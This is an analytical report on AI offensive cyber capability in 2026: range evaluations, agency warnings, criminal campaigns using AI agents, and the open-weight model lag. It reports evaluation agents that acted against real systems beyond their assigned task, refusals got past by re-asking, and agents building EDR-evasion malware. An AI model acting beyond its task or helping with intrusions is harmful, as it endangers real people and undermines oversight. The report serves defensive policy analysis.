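Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside test that covered zero-days more directly. The test's challenges, called FrontierCyber, require a model to discover zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite". Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.

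AISI's newest result is from 8 December. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open-weight Chinese model matched Anthropic's best public model of June on three new ranges, though neither model completed the hardest one.

### From test networks to real ones

A success on a range proves that a model can carry out that attack under those conditions, but a failure proves less, because the attack may succeed with a larger token budget, better software around the model or a later version of it. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so AISI's figures are minimum estimates of what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model with more tokens.

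In other respects they are too high. The lack of defenders probably matters most. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5% chance of alerting a security team that then threw the attacker out, about four attempts in five would end early, even if the model made no mistakes. Nobody has published a detection rate for these models on well-monitored networks, so the true rate could be much higher or lower than 5%. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but even Zero Energy had no security team. An attacker using the public models would also have to get around the safeguards that AISI had switched off.

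Test results also can't show whether or how often anyone will use a model this way. But a test can itself become a real intrusion. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, outside the task it had set. AISI had given the agents internet access to match an attacker's tools, and in a small number of runs they used it against real systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and resumed most testing around the start of October.

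AI-assisted attacks looked less inventive than the models' best test results. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Many real networks still have old weaknesses, so an attacker may have little reason to pay for a model that can find new ones.

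## April to September 2026: the Five Eyes warning and other governments' responses

AISI published its results for Claude Mythos Preview on 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model. Any government could read the results, but many could not use the model. Over the following weeks, governments reached different conclusions about what it could do, and several of those conclusions were based on the same test.

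### Britain's letter and the expected wave of patches

The British ministers for technology and security wrote to business leaders on 15 April. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, relied more on the government's own tests than on Anthropic's announcement. They wrote that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before, and that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight.

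They concentrated on software flaws. New models, they wrote, were becoming able to find these flaws and write the code to exploit them, which had previously taken "rare expertise". They expected that the most serious attacks would no longer depend on a small number of highly skilled criminals. They did not mention AISI's newest finding, that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network attack by itself.

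About a week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, told operators of essential services that Mythos was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than earlier models. It cited the same evaluation as the ministers. The two descriptions are consistent, because Mythos Preview was only somewhat better than its predecessors at single tasks but much better at completing a long series of them. But neither Ofcom nor the ministers explained this, so a company that received both letters would have had trouble judging how serious the risk was.

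The ministers recommended the same precautions as for traditional attacks, such as the government's basic Cyber Essentials certificate. The trade association techUK (2026) noted that Richard Horne of the NCSC made a similar appeal in the Financial Times. The UK government then announced that Jarvis would ask AI companies to help build defences that could find and fix flaws "autonomously", faster than any person. So at least one minister was thinking about AI that acts without step-by-step direction, but as something for defenders to build.

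The NCSC's next warning came on 1 May, in a blog post by its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that he told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. Whitehouse blamed technical debt, the weaknesses that build up when software makers put speed ahead of security. He expected a "forced correction" across open-source, commercial and proprietary software and online services, according to Computer Weekly.

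Whitehouse limited the claim to AI used by "sufficiently skilled and knowledgeable individuals". This resembled the NCSC's position of May 2025 but was broader, because it also covered skilled people who rented a commercial model. The 2025 forecast about zero-days had left them out.

### Australia and New Zealand

Australia first responded on 9 April and was cautious about the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) attributed to Anthropic the claim that Mythos had found flaws that survived decades of human review and millions of automated tests. It called the developments "not unexpected" and told organisations to install updates daily. It also suggested applying all patches regardless of severity, partly because an attacker can combine several minor flaws.

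On 30 April the Australian Signals Directorate, now able to draw on AISI's results, wrote that Mythos was the first model to "autonomously chain those tasks into an end-to-end intrusion". The directorate thus clearly accepted that AI could run an attack in a test, going further than the British ministers had in their letter. It also listed the test's limits, chiefly the absence of defenders and alerts, and concluded that existing controls still slow down AI-enabled attackers if organisations set them up properly.

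Two of the directorate's other points were weaker. It took the model's difficulties with the simulated industrial network as evidence that separating office systems from industrial ones helps, and that expert users still matter. But that version of Mythos Preview got stuck among the ordinary office computers, and a later version completed the same simulation in May. The directorate also wrote that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's flaw-finding techniques with cheap open-weight models, so it was "no longer safe" to assume attackers were many months behind. If it meant AISLE's tests of small models, the evidence was weak. AISI found in December that an open-weight model matched Anthropic's best public model of June, which suggests a lag of around half a year for whole attacks, though the lag could be shorter for finding flaws.

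NCSC New Zealand was less consistent in citing its sources. Its page on frontier AI attributes to Anthropic the claim that Mythos can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits, but states as fact that the model "has already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities". That figure also came from Anthropic. Outsiders had confirmed part of it by then or soon afterwards, but a reader would think the agency had better evidence for the number of flaws than for the exploits.

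New Zealand's NCSC went further in its guidance of 18 June, *Frontier AI* (2026), writing that attackers were "increasingly using AI to discover and exploit vulnerabilities". It warned that some of these, such as zero-days, could be difficult to prevent or detect, and told organisations to assume that attackers would get in. This implies that attackers were already finding zero-days with AI. In February ANSSI had known of no proven case of an attack using a zero-day found with AI, and New Zealand's agency did not describe one.

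### The joint statement of 22 June

Six agency heads from the five countries, two of them American, signed the joint statement. The text, in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), is short and addressed to executives. The signatories contrasted months with years twice and meant something different each time.

Near the beginning of the warning, the agencies predicted that frontier models would "exceed current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defence, adding, "The timeline is not years, it is months." This forecast would be hard to prove wrong because the agencies did not specify whose expectations they meant, how many months they had in mind or what would count as a transformation. They also used none of the probability terms that British analysts use in formal assessments.

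Near the end they wrote that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". This claim is about how long an organisation can rely on its last risk assessment, and the evidence for it is much better. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, a year-old estimate is too low by a factor of eight. At the older rate of eight months, the factor is 2.8. Parts of the NCSC's own March article were out of date within two months.

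On the two capabilities in dispute, the agencies committed themselves to little:

| Question | What the agencies wrote |
| --- | --- |
| Can AI run an intrusion? | Nothing; the text does not mention autonomy or agents |
| Can AI find zero-days? | Unknown flaws, including zero-days, "will emerge" as AI systems evolve |
| Has anyone seen it in real attacks? | Adversaries already use AI to move "faster and more effectively"; no cases |
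| Has anyone shown it in tests? | Nothing |
| By when? | Months, for models to exceed expectations |
| By whom? | AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors", of no particular kind |

The line about zero-days could refer either to flaws that AI will find in ordinary software or to flaws in the AI systems themselves. The agencies were clearer about what happens after discovery, and warned twice that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. This warning applies to known vulnerabilities as much as to zero-days. It is also the basis for the agencies' most specific advice, which is to install updates faster, especially on operational systems with long update cycles, and to treat unsupported systems as a serious liability.

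The joint statement did not mention autonomy, although Australia had already accepted AISI's result in its own name. All five governments had to agree on the text, and a statement for company boards may not have needed to address autonomy, since the advice would have been the same. New Zealand's NCSC introduced the statement to local readers in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), which was more specific about flaws. It referred to frontier AI's ability to "identify and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale", and the agency's head told organisations to expect significantly more vulnerabilities and incidents.

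Australia moved towards planning for AI-run intrusions. On 5 August the Australian Signals Directorate told boards to prepare for incidents in an "agentic AI-driven threat environment".

### What the headlines added

Several news outlets reported a more definite and alarming forecast than the agencies had made. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) placed the threat in the future, but the agencies had written that AI "is already here" and that adversaries were using it. The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are 'months' away* did much the same.

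CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*, an AFP story, changed the statement's meaning in another way. The agencies had written that assumptions about risk could become outdated, but the story presented this as a warning that AI models would soon "outsmart prevailing cybersecurity know-how". Nothing in the statement suggests that existing defences will stop working, and the agencies told executives that success would come from "getting the basics right".

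CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that the agencies expected models with advanced hacking abilities to be broadly available to the public within the year, but the timeline in their statement was not about public access. The forecast was still reasonable, and CyberScoop supported it by noting that open-source models had been running six to eight months behind the leading companies. CyberScoop also noted that the agencies had cited no secret sources. The article quotes Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee in the US House of Representatives, as saying the statement supported the view that China was months or weeks from matching American AI, although the statement does not mention China.

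### France's answers

ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, gave the agency's view of Mythos when answering questions from members of parliament. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that neither ANSSI nor ENISA had published an official position on the model by 29 May.

Strubel testified under oath on 30 April to a committee investigating France's digital dependencies. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026), records that the committee's president asked whether ANSSI had had access to Mythos. It had not, and Strubel said the agency was working from indirect accounts, which called for some caution. He said these accounts pointed more to a milestone on an existing path than to a break. He added that other developers were already reaching comparable levels and that the next models would go further.

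He then said that AI was getting better at finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, but that this did not mean a model like Mythos could carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. A person still had to run the attack, he said, which meant understanding the victim's infrastructure and putting the actions in order.

This was a change from the doubts about AI and software flaws that ANSSI had expressed less than three months earlier. On AI-run attacks, Strubel kept to the agency's earlier position or even hardened it slightly. In February ANSSI had reported only what it had identified itself, whereas Strubel now gave a judgement about who runs attacks.

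That judgement fits poorly with AISI's test, in which Mythos Preview worked out a network's layout and chose its own sequence of actions. But AISI gave the model its initial access and left out defenders, so the test did not cover a whole attack on a real organisation. Strubel did not discuss the test in his answer, so it is unclear whether he discounted it or had something else in mind.

Strubel's main concern was that defenders were already losing without AI. He said that researchers and companies disclose about 50,000 vulnerabilities a year, a number that had grown by an average of 18% a year over five years. He also said that attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication. That would be more than 16,000 a year and is probably a slip. Two weeks later, a member of parliament quoting ANSSI's annual report gave the figure as 29% of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited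 in 2025, a much smaller group than those disclosed. The corrected figure still supports Strubel's point, because organisations can't patch in time to stop an attack on the day of publication.

He proposed preventing flaws instead of racing to repair them. He wanted software makers to use AI throughout development, and could imagine a future European rule requiring every digital product to undergo AI analysis before sale. He recognized that this might make Europe dependent on the tools' suppliers.

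On 13 May, Strubel repeated to the defence committee that AI sped up existing trends and was not a total break (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 67*, 2026). He expected a significant increase in incidents "in the coming years". ANSSI had handled about 1,360 incidents in both 2024 and 2025, so readers can check his forecast against a baseline, which the Five Eyes forecast lacked. His timescale was longer than the Five Eyes', but he may not have disagreed with them, because he was counting successful attacks while they were describing AI models.

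The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, was more impressed by the model and more suspicious of the company. It published its note in April and the English version, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), in June. The council called AI's progress in searching for vulnerabilities "unprecedented". It also warned that describing a model as dangerous is a clever way to advertise it, and noted that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 as too risky and then released it the same year.

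The comparison has limited force because nobody outside OpenAI had tested GPT-2's dangers the way AISI tested Mythos Preview. The council drew reassurance from the British test, writing that AISI had tempered the excitement by finding that Mythos could exploit systems with weak security. This accurately reports one of AISI's conclusions but omits that no earlier model had completed the range. Two days after the same results were published, Kendall and Jarvis had used them to tell companies that the threat was changing.

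The council asked for a European system for evaluating models, built around INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation and security. It wrote that France suffered from "a strong information asymmetry" compared with Britain, the United States and China.

### Germany, the European Union and Asia

Of the European agencies, the BSI went furthest in accepting that something important had changed. Its president, Claudia Plattner, expected upheavals in "the vulnerability landscape as a whole", according to heise's *Anthropic AI Mythos*. The agency had not tested Anthropic's model, but it was in contact with the company and had learned something from the developers about how the model worked. In 2024 the BSI had written that AI able to find and exploit zero-days by itself did not exist, so Plattner's remark reversed the direction of its advice on vulnerabilities. Her remark did not address the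 agency's other 2024 judgement, that no AI agent could break into any infrastructure independently.

EU institutions asked for access first. On 28 April European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission still had no access to Project Glasswing. ActuIA contrasted this with the Bank of England, which had received a briefing from Anthropic. The president of Germany's central bank made a similar complaint in Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026), arguing that all relevant institutions should have the technology so that competition is not distorted. By 2 June the Commission's efforts had produced a result, with Table.Media's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reporting that ENISA would get access to Mythos.

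Singapore issued advice without waiting for access to the models, and it did not endorse the strongest claims about them. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 15 April, names no company or model. It says that frontier models can "reportedly" cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours, and that there had so far been no signs of misuse. It describes the models' skill as "approaching or complementing" that of human practitioners.

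The agency was less careful later in the advisory, when explaining its recommendations. It wrote without qualification or evidence that AI-enhanced attacks "can execute complex multi-stage operations rapidly" and can move quickly through a network once inside. Such sentences may be there mainly to justify the advice. The agency also used "end-to-end" to describe finding a flaw, judging whether anyone could exploit it and suggesting a patch, whereas the British and Australian documents use the term to describe an attack.

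Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, passed on the British warning about patches. Its *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026) says that "highly skilled threat actors" can now find hidden flaws faster. Whitehouse had written more broadly of skilled individuals, who include the defenders whose discoveries would cause most of the patches.

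### Whether unequal access explains the differences

Britain had tested Mythos Preview before issuing its warnings, while France, Germany and the EU had not. This difference may explain the disagreement. Strubel gave the lack of access as a reason for caution. The wording of several documents also fits this explanation, since agencies without their own results tended to write "according to Anthropic" or "reportedly", while the British ministers could cite AISI.

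| Who | Evidence on Mythos | AI finding and exploiting flaws | AI running an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kendall and Jarvis, 15 April | AISI's tests | Becoming able to do expert work | Not discussed |
| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 15 April | Reports by others | Months of work "reportedly" cut to hours | Asserted in passing |
| BSI president, April | Talks with the developers | Expected upheavals | Not discussed |
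| Australian Signals Directorate, 30 April | AISI's published tests | Main threat from AI | Yes, in a test with limits |
| ANSSI director, 30 April | Indirect accounts | Increasingly able | No, people still run the attack |

The last two rows show the clearest disagreement, with Australia and France giving nearly opposite answers about AI-run attacks on the same day. Access to the model does not explain this disagreement well. The Australian Signals Directorate cited no test of its own, only the AISI report, which had been public for 17 days and which ANSSI could also have read. On AI discovery of flaws, the BSI was at least as emphatic as the British ministers, though it had not tested anything.

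France also had other ways to learn what such models could do. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by 30 April, and in AISI's tests it completed the 32-step range as often as the first version of Mythos Preview did. An agency with a good cyber range could therefore have seen much the same behaviour without Anthropic's permission, although the safeguards on a commercial version might have interfered. AISI had spent more than two years building ranges and learning how to run agents on them. The French council was probably right to ask for the ability to evaluate models, which takes longer to acquire than access to them.

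Access may have mattered indirectly. Britain and Australia share intelligence, and the directorate wrote that it was following frontier AI "in close consultation with Five Eyes partners". It may have trusted AISI's report more because it could ask questions about it, or because it had seen results that AISI did not publish. The agency of New Zealand, a smaller member of the alliance, reported in June that it was "accessing frontier AI models" and working with their developers. French officials did not publicly mention any comparable access to the British evaluators.

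The remaining difference between Strubel and the Australians probably comes from what each meant by an attack. The Australians were describing a simulation that began inside the network, while Strubel was talking about an attack from beginning to end. His agency's knowledge comes largely from investigating real victims. He was also speaking to a committee on digital dependencies, where a French official has good reason to play down a foreign company's announcement. Similarly, British ministers who called AISI "the most advanced capability of any government" had reason to play up its findings.

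### The American restrictions of June

In June foreign governments and companies learned that they could also lose access to a model they already had. The US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June, and the company shut off access to both until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

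According to CyberScoop, a cyber threat intelligence report from Amazon convinced the administration to impose the controls, but older Claude models and open-source Chinese ones could already do what the report described. Anthropic called the decision a "misunderstanding". If CyberScoop is right, attackers could have switched to those other models, so the controls would have done little to keep these abilities from them. The controls did cut off organisations that were using the new models.

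France's AI council, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, responded with a second note. *Dependance Day ?* (2026) described the suspension as unilateral, without notice and aimed at non-Americans, and called for more European autonomy. The only American reason it mentioned was national security. The restrictions came ten days after the news that ENISA would be able to use Mythos, though that promise presumably concerned the older Mythos Preview.

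Australian officials thought the importance of access to frontier models was exaggerated, at least for defence. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* quotes advice from the Department of Home Affairs that government bodies "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models". The Australian Signals Directorate argued that good software around a mid-tier model, which it calls a harness, can produce results comparable to those of the best models. One of its examples was Microsoft's MDASH, in which more than 100 specialised agents look for flaws, debate them and try to prove them. The British government's trial on its own source code had suggested the same.

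This helps an agency that wants to find its own flaws, but is less useful for judging what an attacker with the best model could do, as ANSSI had to in April. Access for defence also carries a risk. In a question about ENISA's negotiations, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, a French member of parliament warned that letting a company under American law scan sensitive systems could give it a list of the country's vulnerabilities.

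## 2026: evidence on whether criminals and unskilled attackers have these capabilities

Restricting access to a model helps only if attackers can't do the same damage some other way. In 2024 the NCSC argued that the need for data, expertise and money would limit advanced uses of AI to a few capable states. During 2026 technology and security companies published detailed accounts of criminals using AI, so that argument can be checked against real attacks.

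### The February campaign against FortiGate devices

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. Companies use these devices to filter traffic at the edge of their networks and to give staff remote access. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes the attacker as one person or a small group with low-to-medium skill, probably motivated by money, and with no known link to a state.

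The attacker got in through management pages that the devices' owners had left open to the internet, with weak or reused passwords and no second login check. The attacker did not exploit any flaw in the devices, new or old. From each device, the attacker then took a configuration file containing more passwords and a description of the network behind it.

The attacker used AI at every stage, through at least two commercial services that Amazon did not name. The attacker used one to write most of the tools and draw up attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates, and turned to another when stuck inside a particular network. The attacker once gave this other service a victim's entire internal layout, with working credentials, and asked how to reach more machines. Amazon thought so many custom tools would normally point to a well-resourced development team.

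In several organisations the attacker took over the system that manages all user accounts, then targeted the backup servers, as ransomware groups often do before encrypting a victim's data. In its 2024 table, the NCSC had forecast that AI would not help such attackers with lateral movement over a two-year period. The campaign began about two weeks before that period ended.

But the attacker failed at almost everything except the simplest routes of attack. The AI's commands were accurate, yet the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan, or fix an exploit that didn't work. The attacker's notes list patched services, closed ports and one victim whose key systems were "well-protected". After these failures, the attacker moved on to easier targets. An attacker who fails 99 times in 100 can still compromise 600 devices by trying 60,000, and a test against one fixed network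 would not measure the advantage of trying many targets.

A person was still running the tools, so the intrusion was not autonomous. The case is also probably a poor guide to what better criminals do with AI. Amazon learned so much because the attacker had left plans, source code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server, a mistake that more skilled groups are less likely to make.

### Agents that tested malware

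In May 2026 the security company Sophos found an attacker running about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network, according to its *AI Security 2026* (2026). The agents were writing malware and testing it against security products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. They produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 techniques for avoiding detection, though these figures do not measure how many of the techniques worked. The attacker later used the output to deploy ransomware and steal data.

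In June, Sophos reported that criminals had used AI agents to build tools for evading endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. The agents worked through a commercial coding program, and one of them, running on Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules for the others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* adds that a person reviewed each round and that the finished malware contained no AI. Sophos did not think the techniques were new. The case matches the NCSC's 2025 forecast that skilled attackers would use automation to avoid detection, except that the attackers were criminals who rented their AI.

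Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) explains that one component of the toolkit followed predefined workflows, choosing its next steps inside a network according to what earlier steps had found. An investigator who saw only the victim's side could have mistaken this for an AI-run intrusion. ANSSI's difficulty in recognising AI can therefore lead investigators to report false cases as well as miss real ones.

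### Attacks with less human direction

AI acted more autonomously in later cases. In the second quarter of 2026, a financially motivated attacker took over an organisation's cloud infrastructure and ran a team of AI agents on it. ITPro, reporting on Google's findings, wrote that the attacker planned, built and launched a mass credential-theft campaign in under six hours. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and instructions prepared in advance. CyberInsider described such systems as able to troubleshoot their own failures. That ability is probably more important than the speed, and the February attacker lacked it even with an AI's advice.

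In November Google reported on a framework that wrote and launched exploits without human input. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) notes that the flaws already had patches. This fits the NCSC's safest forecast of 2025, that attackers would almost certainly get better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, and shows that they could do so with nobody approving each step. It does not show that the framework could complete an advanced attack from start to finish. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that both state groups and criminals were increasingly using generative AI, including multi-agent frameworks.

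### A zero-day that criminals probably found with AI

In February, ANSSI had found no proven case of anyone exploiting a zero-day discovered by generative AI. On 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described something close to one. Prominent cybercriminals had planned a mass attack together on a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing computer systems. They had a script that used an undisclosed flaw to bypass two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password.

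Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped the criminals both find the flaw and build the exploit, based on the script's structure and content. The code had many textbook-style explanations, unusually tidy help menus, and a severity score for the flaw that a model had evidently made up. Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, so it presumably had no record of their prompts.

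The style of the script is good evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. The kind of flaw is some further evidence that a model found it. The tool's developer had built in an exception that contradicted the login rules, and Google considers language models good at noticing such contradictions. Fuzzers tend to miss them because they look for crashes, but human reviewers can notice them too.

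It is also unclear whether the exploit harmed anyone. Google alerted the tool's maker and wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the criminals' own errors had probably also interfered with the attack, and that a patch was available. The exploit required a valid username and password.

The French finding can still hold if read strictly, because Google inferred AI's role in the discovery and did not confirm a victim, but the finding had become much less reassuring. New Zealand's NCSC may have had this case in mind when it wrote in June that attackers were increasingly using AI to discover vulnerabilities. The July breach of Hugging Face may be a better example of AI using new flaws in a real intrusion, since Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) credits the model with discovering them itself, but no criminal was behind that breach.

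This evidence suggests that AI-assisted zero-day work had spread from capable states to established criminals, but it does not show that novices can find zero-days. Google called the people behind the May exploit prominent, and they were organised enough to plan a mass campaign. The least skilled attackers, such as the one Amazon described, were still breaking in through weak passwords.

### How the capability spreads

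Most of the criminals in these cases used ordinary commercial services. Google described how some attackers use middleware to get anonymous access to premium models, and automated systems to register repeatedly for free trials. An AI company that bans such a user may therefore lose its ability to monitor the attacker without stopping the attack. States use commercial models too, as in the Chinese campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

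Criminals could also gain these capabilities through ready-made software. A suspected Chinese group used two agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm, according to Google. One automated reconnaissance and kept a running record of possible ways in, while the other looked for flaws and checked them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. If tools that anyone can download are good enough for capable states, a criminal using them may not be far behind on those steps. The instructions prepared for the six-hour campaign could spread the same way, because a text file is as easy to copy as a program.

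Google also found attackers experimenting with a plug-in for Claude that contained knowledge from over 85,000 real vulnerabilities, collected by a Chinese bug-bounty platform between 2010 and 2016. This collection was on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and attackers could use it without training a new model, whereas the NCSC had expected good data to be scarce outside highly capable states. The collection is old and consists of flaws rather than working malware, so it would not replace everything an intelligence service has.

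Developers can do least to stop attackers who use open-weight models. A company can monitor a commercial model, improve its safeguards or withdraw it, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full-length attempt at its corporate range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the others, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Opus.

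### Restricted release, safeguards and skill

Developers have tried to slow the spread of these capabilities by controlling who gets their strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Chinese company Z.ai, which announced GLM-5.3 in August, held back the model's weights while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It published them within weeks, so the delay gave defenders little extra time.

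Safeguards inside open-weight models have been weak even before anyone tries to remove them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

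The need for skill has held up better. The February attacker had accurate instructions and still could not deal with surprises. The criminals with the zero-day apparently made mistakes using it, and the operator in the Sophos case reviewed each round of the agents' work. People still had to judge whether the AI's output was right. But that need shrinks as agents learn to test their own work, and the troubleshooting in the six-hour campaign suggests it was already shrinking by mid-year.

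### How long open-weight models take to catch up

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used the Cyber ECI, an index that puts models' results on cybersecurity tests onto one scale. The lag is the time since closed models had about the same score as the best open one. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

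| Model | Access | Date | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | Best open model in October 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, selected users | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Best closed models in October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 scores between the closed models of March and April, which were six to seven months old by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests, so a gap of two or three points may mean little.

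AISI measures the lag between a model's release and the release of an open model that matches it. In July it compared models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the longer ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's estimate does not mean that the gap had widened again, because GLM-5.3 came out in August and would be only about four or five months behind if measured between release dates.

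With a lag of six to seven months, anyone could download a model in October or November with a capability that a closed model first showed in April 2026. AISI's range gives August to November. Both estimates assume that open models catch up with a sudden jump as quickly as they do with steady progress. The closed frontier rose eight points between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, which came out about a month apart, so GLM-5.3 could be only a short time behind April's models and still be much less capable than the best of them. AISI similarly warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict when open models would match the spring's jump.

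Open-weight models seem to have matched Claude Mythos Preview on schedule. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to June's Claude Mythos 5, became available for download in November. Mythos 5 is probably at least as capable as April's Mythos Preview, in which case open-weight models took about seven months at most to match the preview. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same.

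This also shows that some commentators drew conclusions too early. In June, Uren (2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate about Mythos moot. The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, which CAISI's full assessment found "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Uren was right about the direction of progress, but the evidence for the claim came several months later.

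Defenders cannot count on having seven months, because that period applies only to attackers who wait for a model without restrictions. GPT-5.5 was on sale in April, and a criminal who could get past its safeguards could have used it then. But attackers who download a model also need the hardware to run it and the skill to use it, so attacks could come some time after the weights are released.

### Whether established defences are enough

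Amazon concluded from the February campaign that strong security basics are the most effective countermeasure, and the attacker's notes support this. Owners who had installed updates and closed unused connections mostly kept the attacker out of their important systems. A second login check would probably have stopped most of the break-ins at the start.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published in the autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) quoted his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and that there was little public sign of harm more than a month after the release of its weights. He expected AI to accelerate familiar attacks without causing a sudden change in risk. He also pointed out that someone with a browser exploit still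 has to get victims to visit a malicious page.

His test was weaker than he thought. GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so its release could not show what would have happened if Mythos had leaked. A month is also a short time to wait for evidence, because victims may take much longer to discover an intrusion and may never learn whether AI was involved.

Lambert became less sure in late October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". He still largely stood by his argument, but was "nervous about it" and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult adjustment. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence because each one is a flaw that somebody reported, often so that the maker could fix it. Lambert thought that overworked response teams could be a sign of the system working. He also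 mentioned a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but noted that the industry had a long history of such hacks before AI.

Attackers can also exploit a flaw before an update is available. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested this on Firefox, whose developers publish the code for security fixes before the finished update reaches users. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from those fixes and built working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the work as autonomous and reports that Firefox has over 200 million users. The flaws were not zero-days, because Firefox's maker knew about them, but even a user who installed every update immediately would have been exposed for a time. This was a controlled test, and an attacker would still have had to reach the victims.

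The zero-day that Google found in May let criminals bypass another standard defence, multi-factor authentication, in one widely used tool. Amazon had recommended this defence to keep out attackers like the one in February. Other defences still helped, since the criminals needed a valid password first. An organisation with several independent layers of protection could remain safe if one failed.

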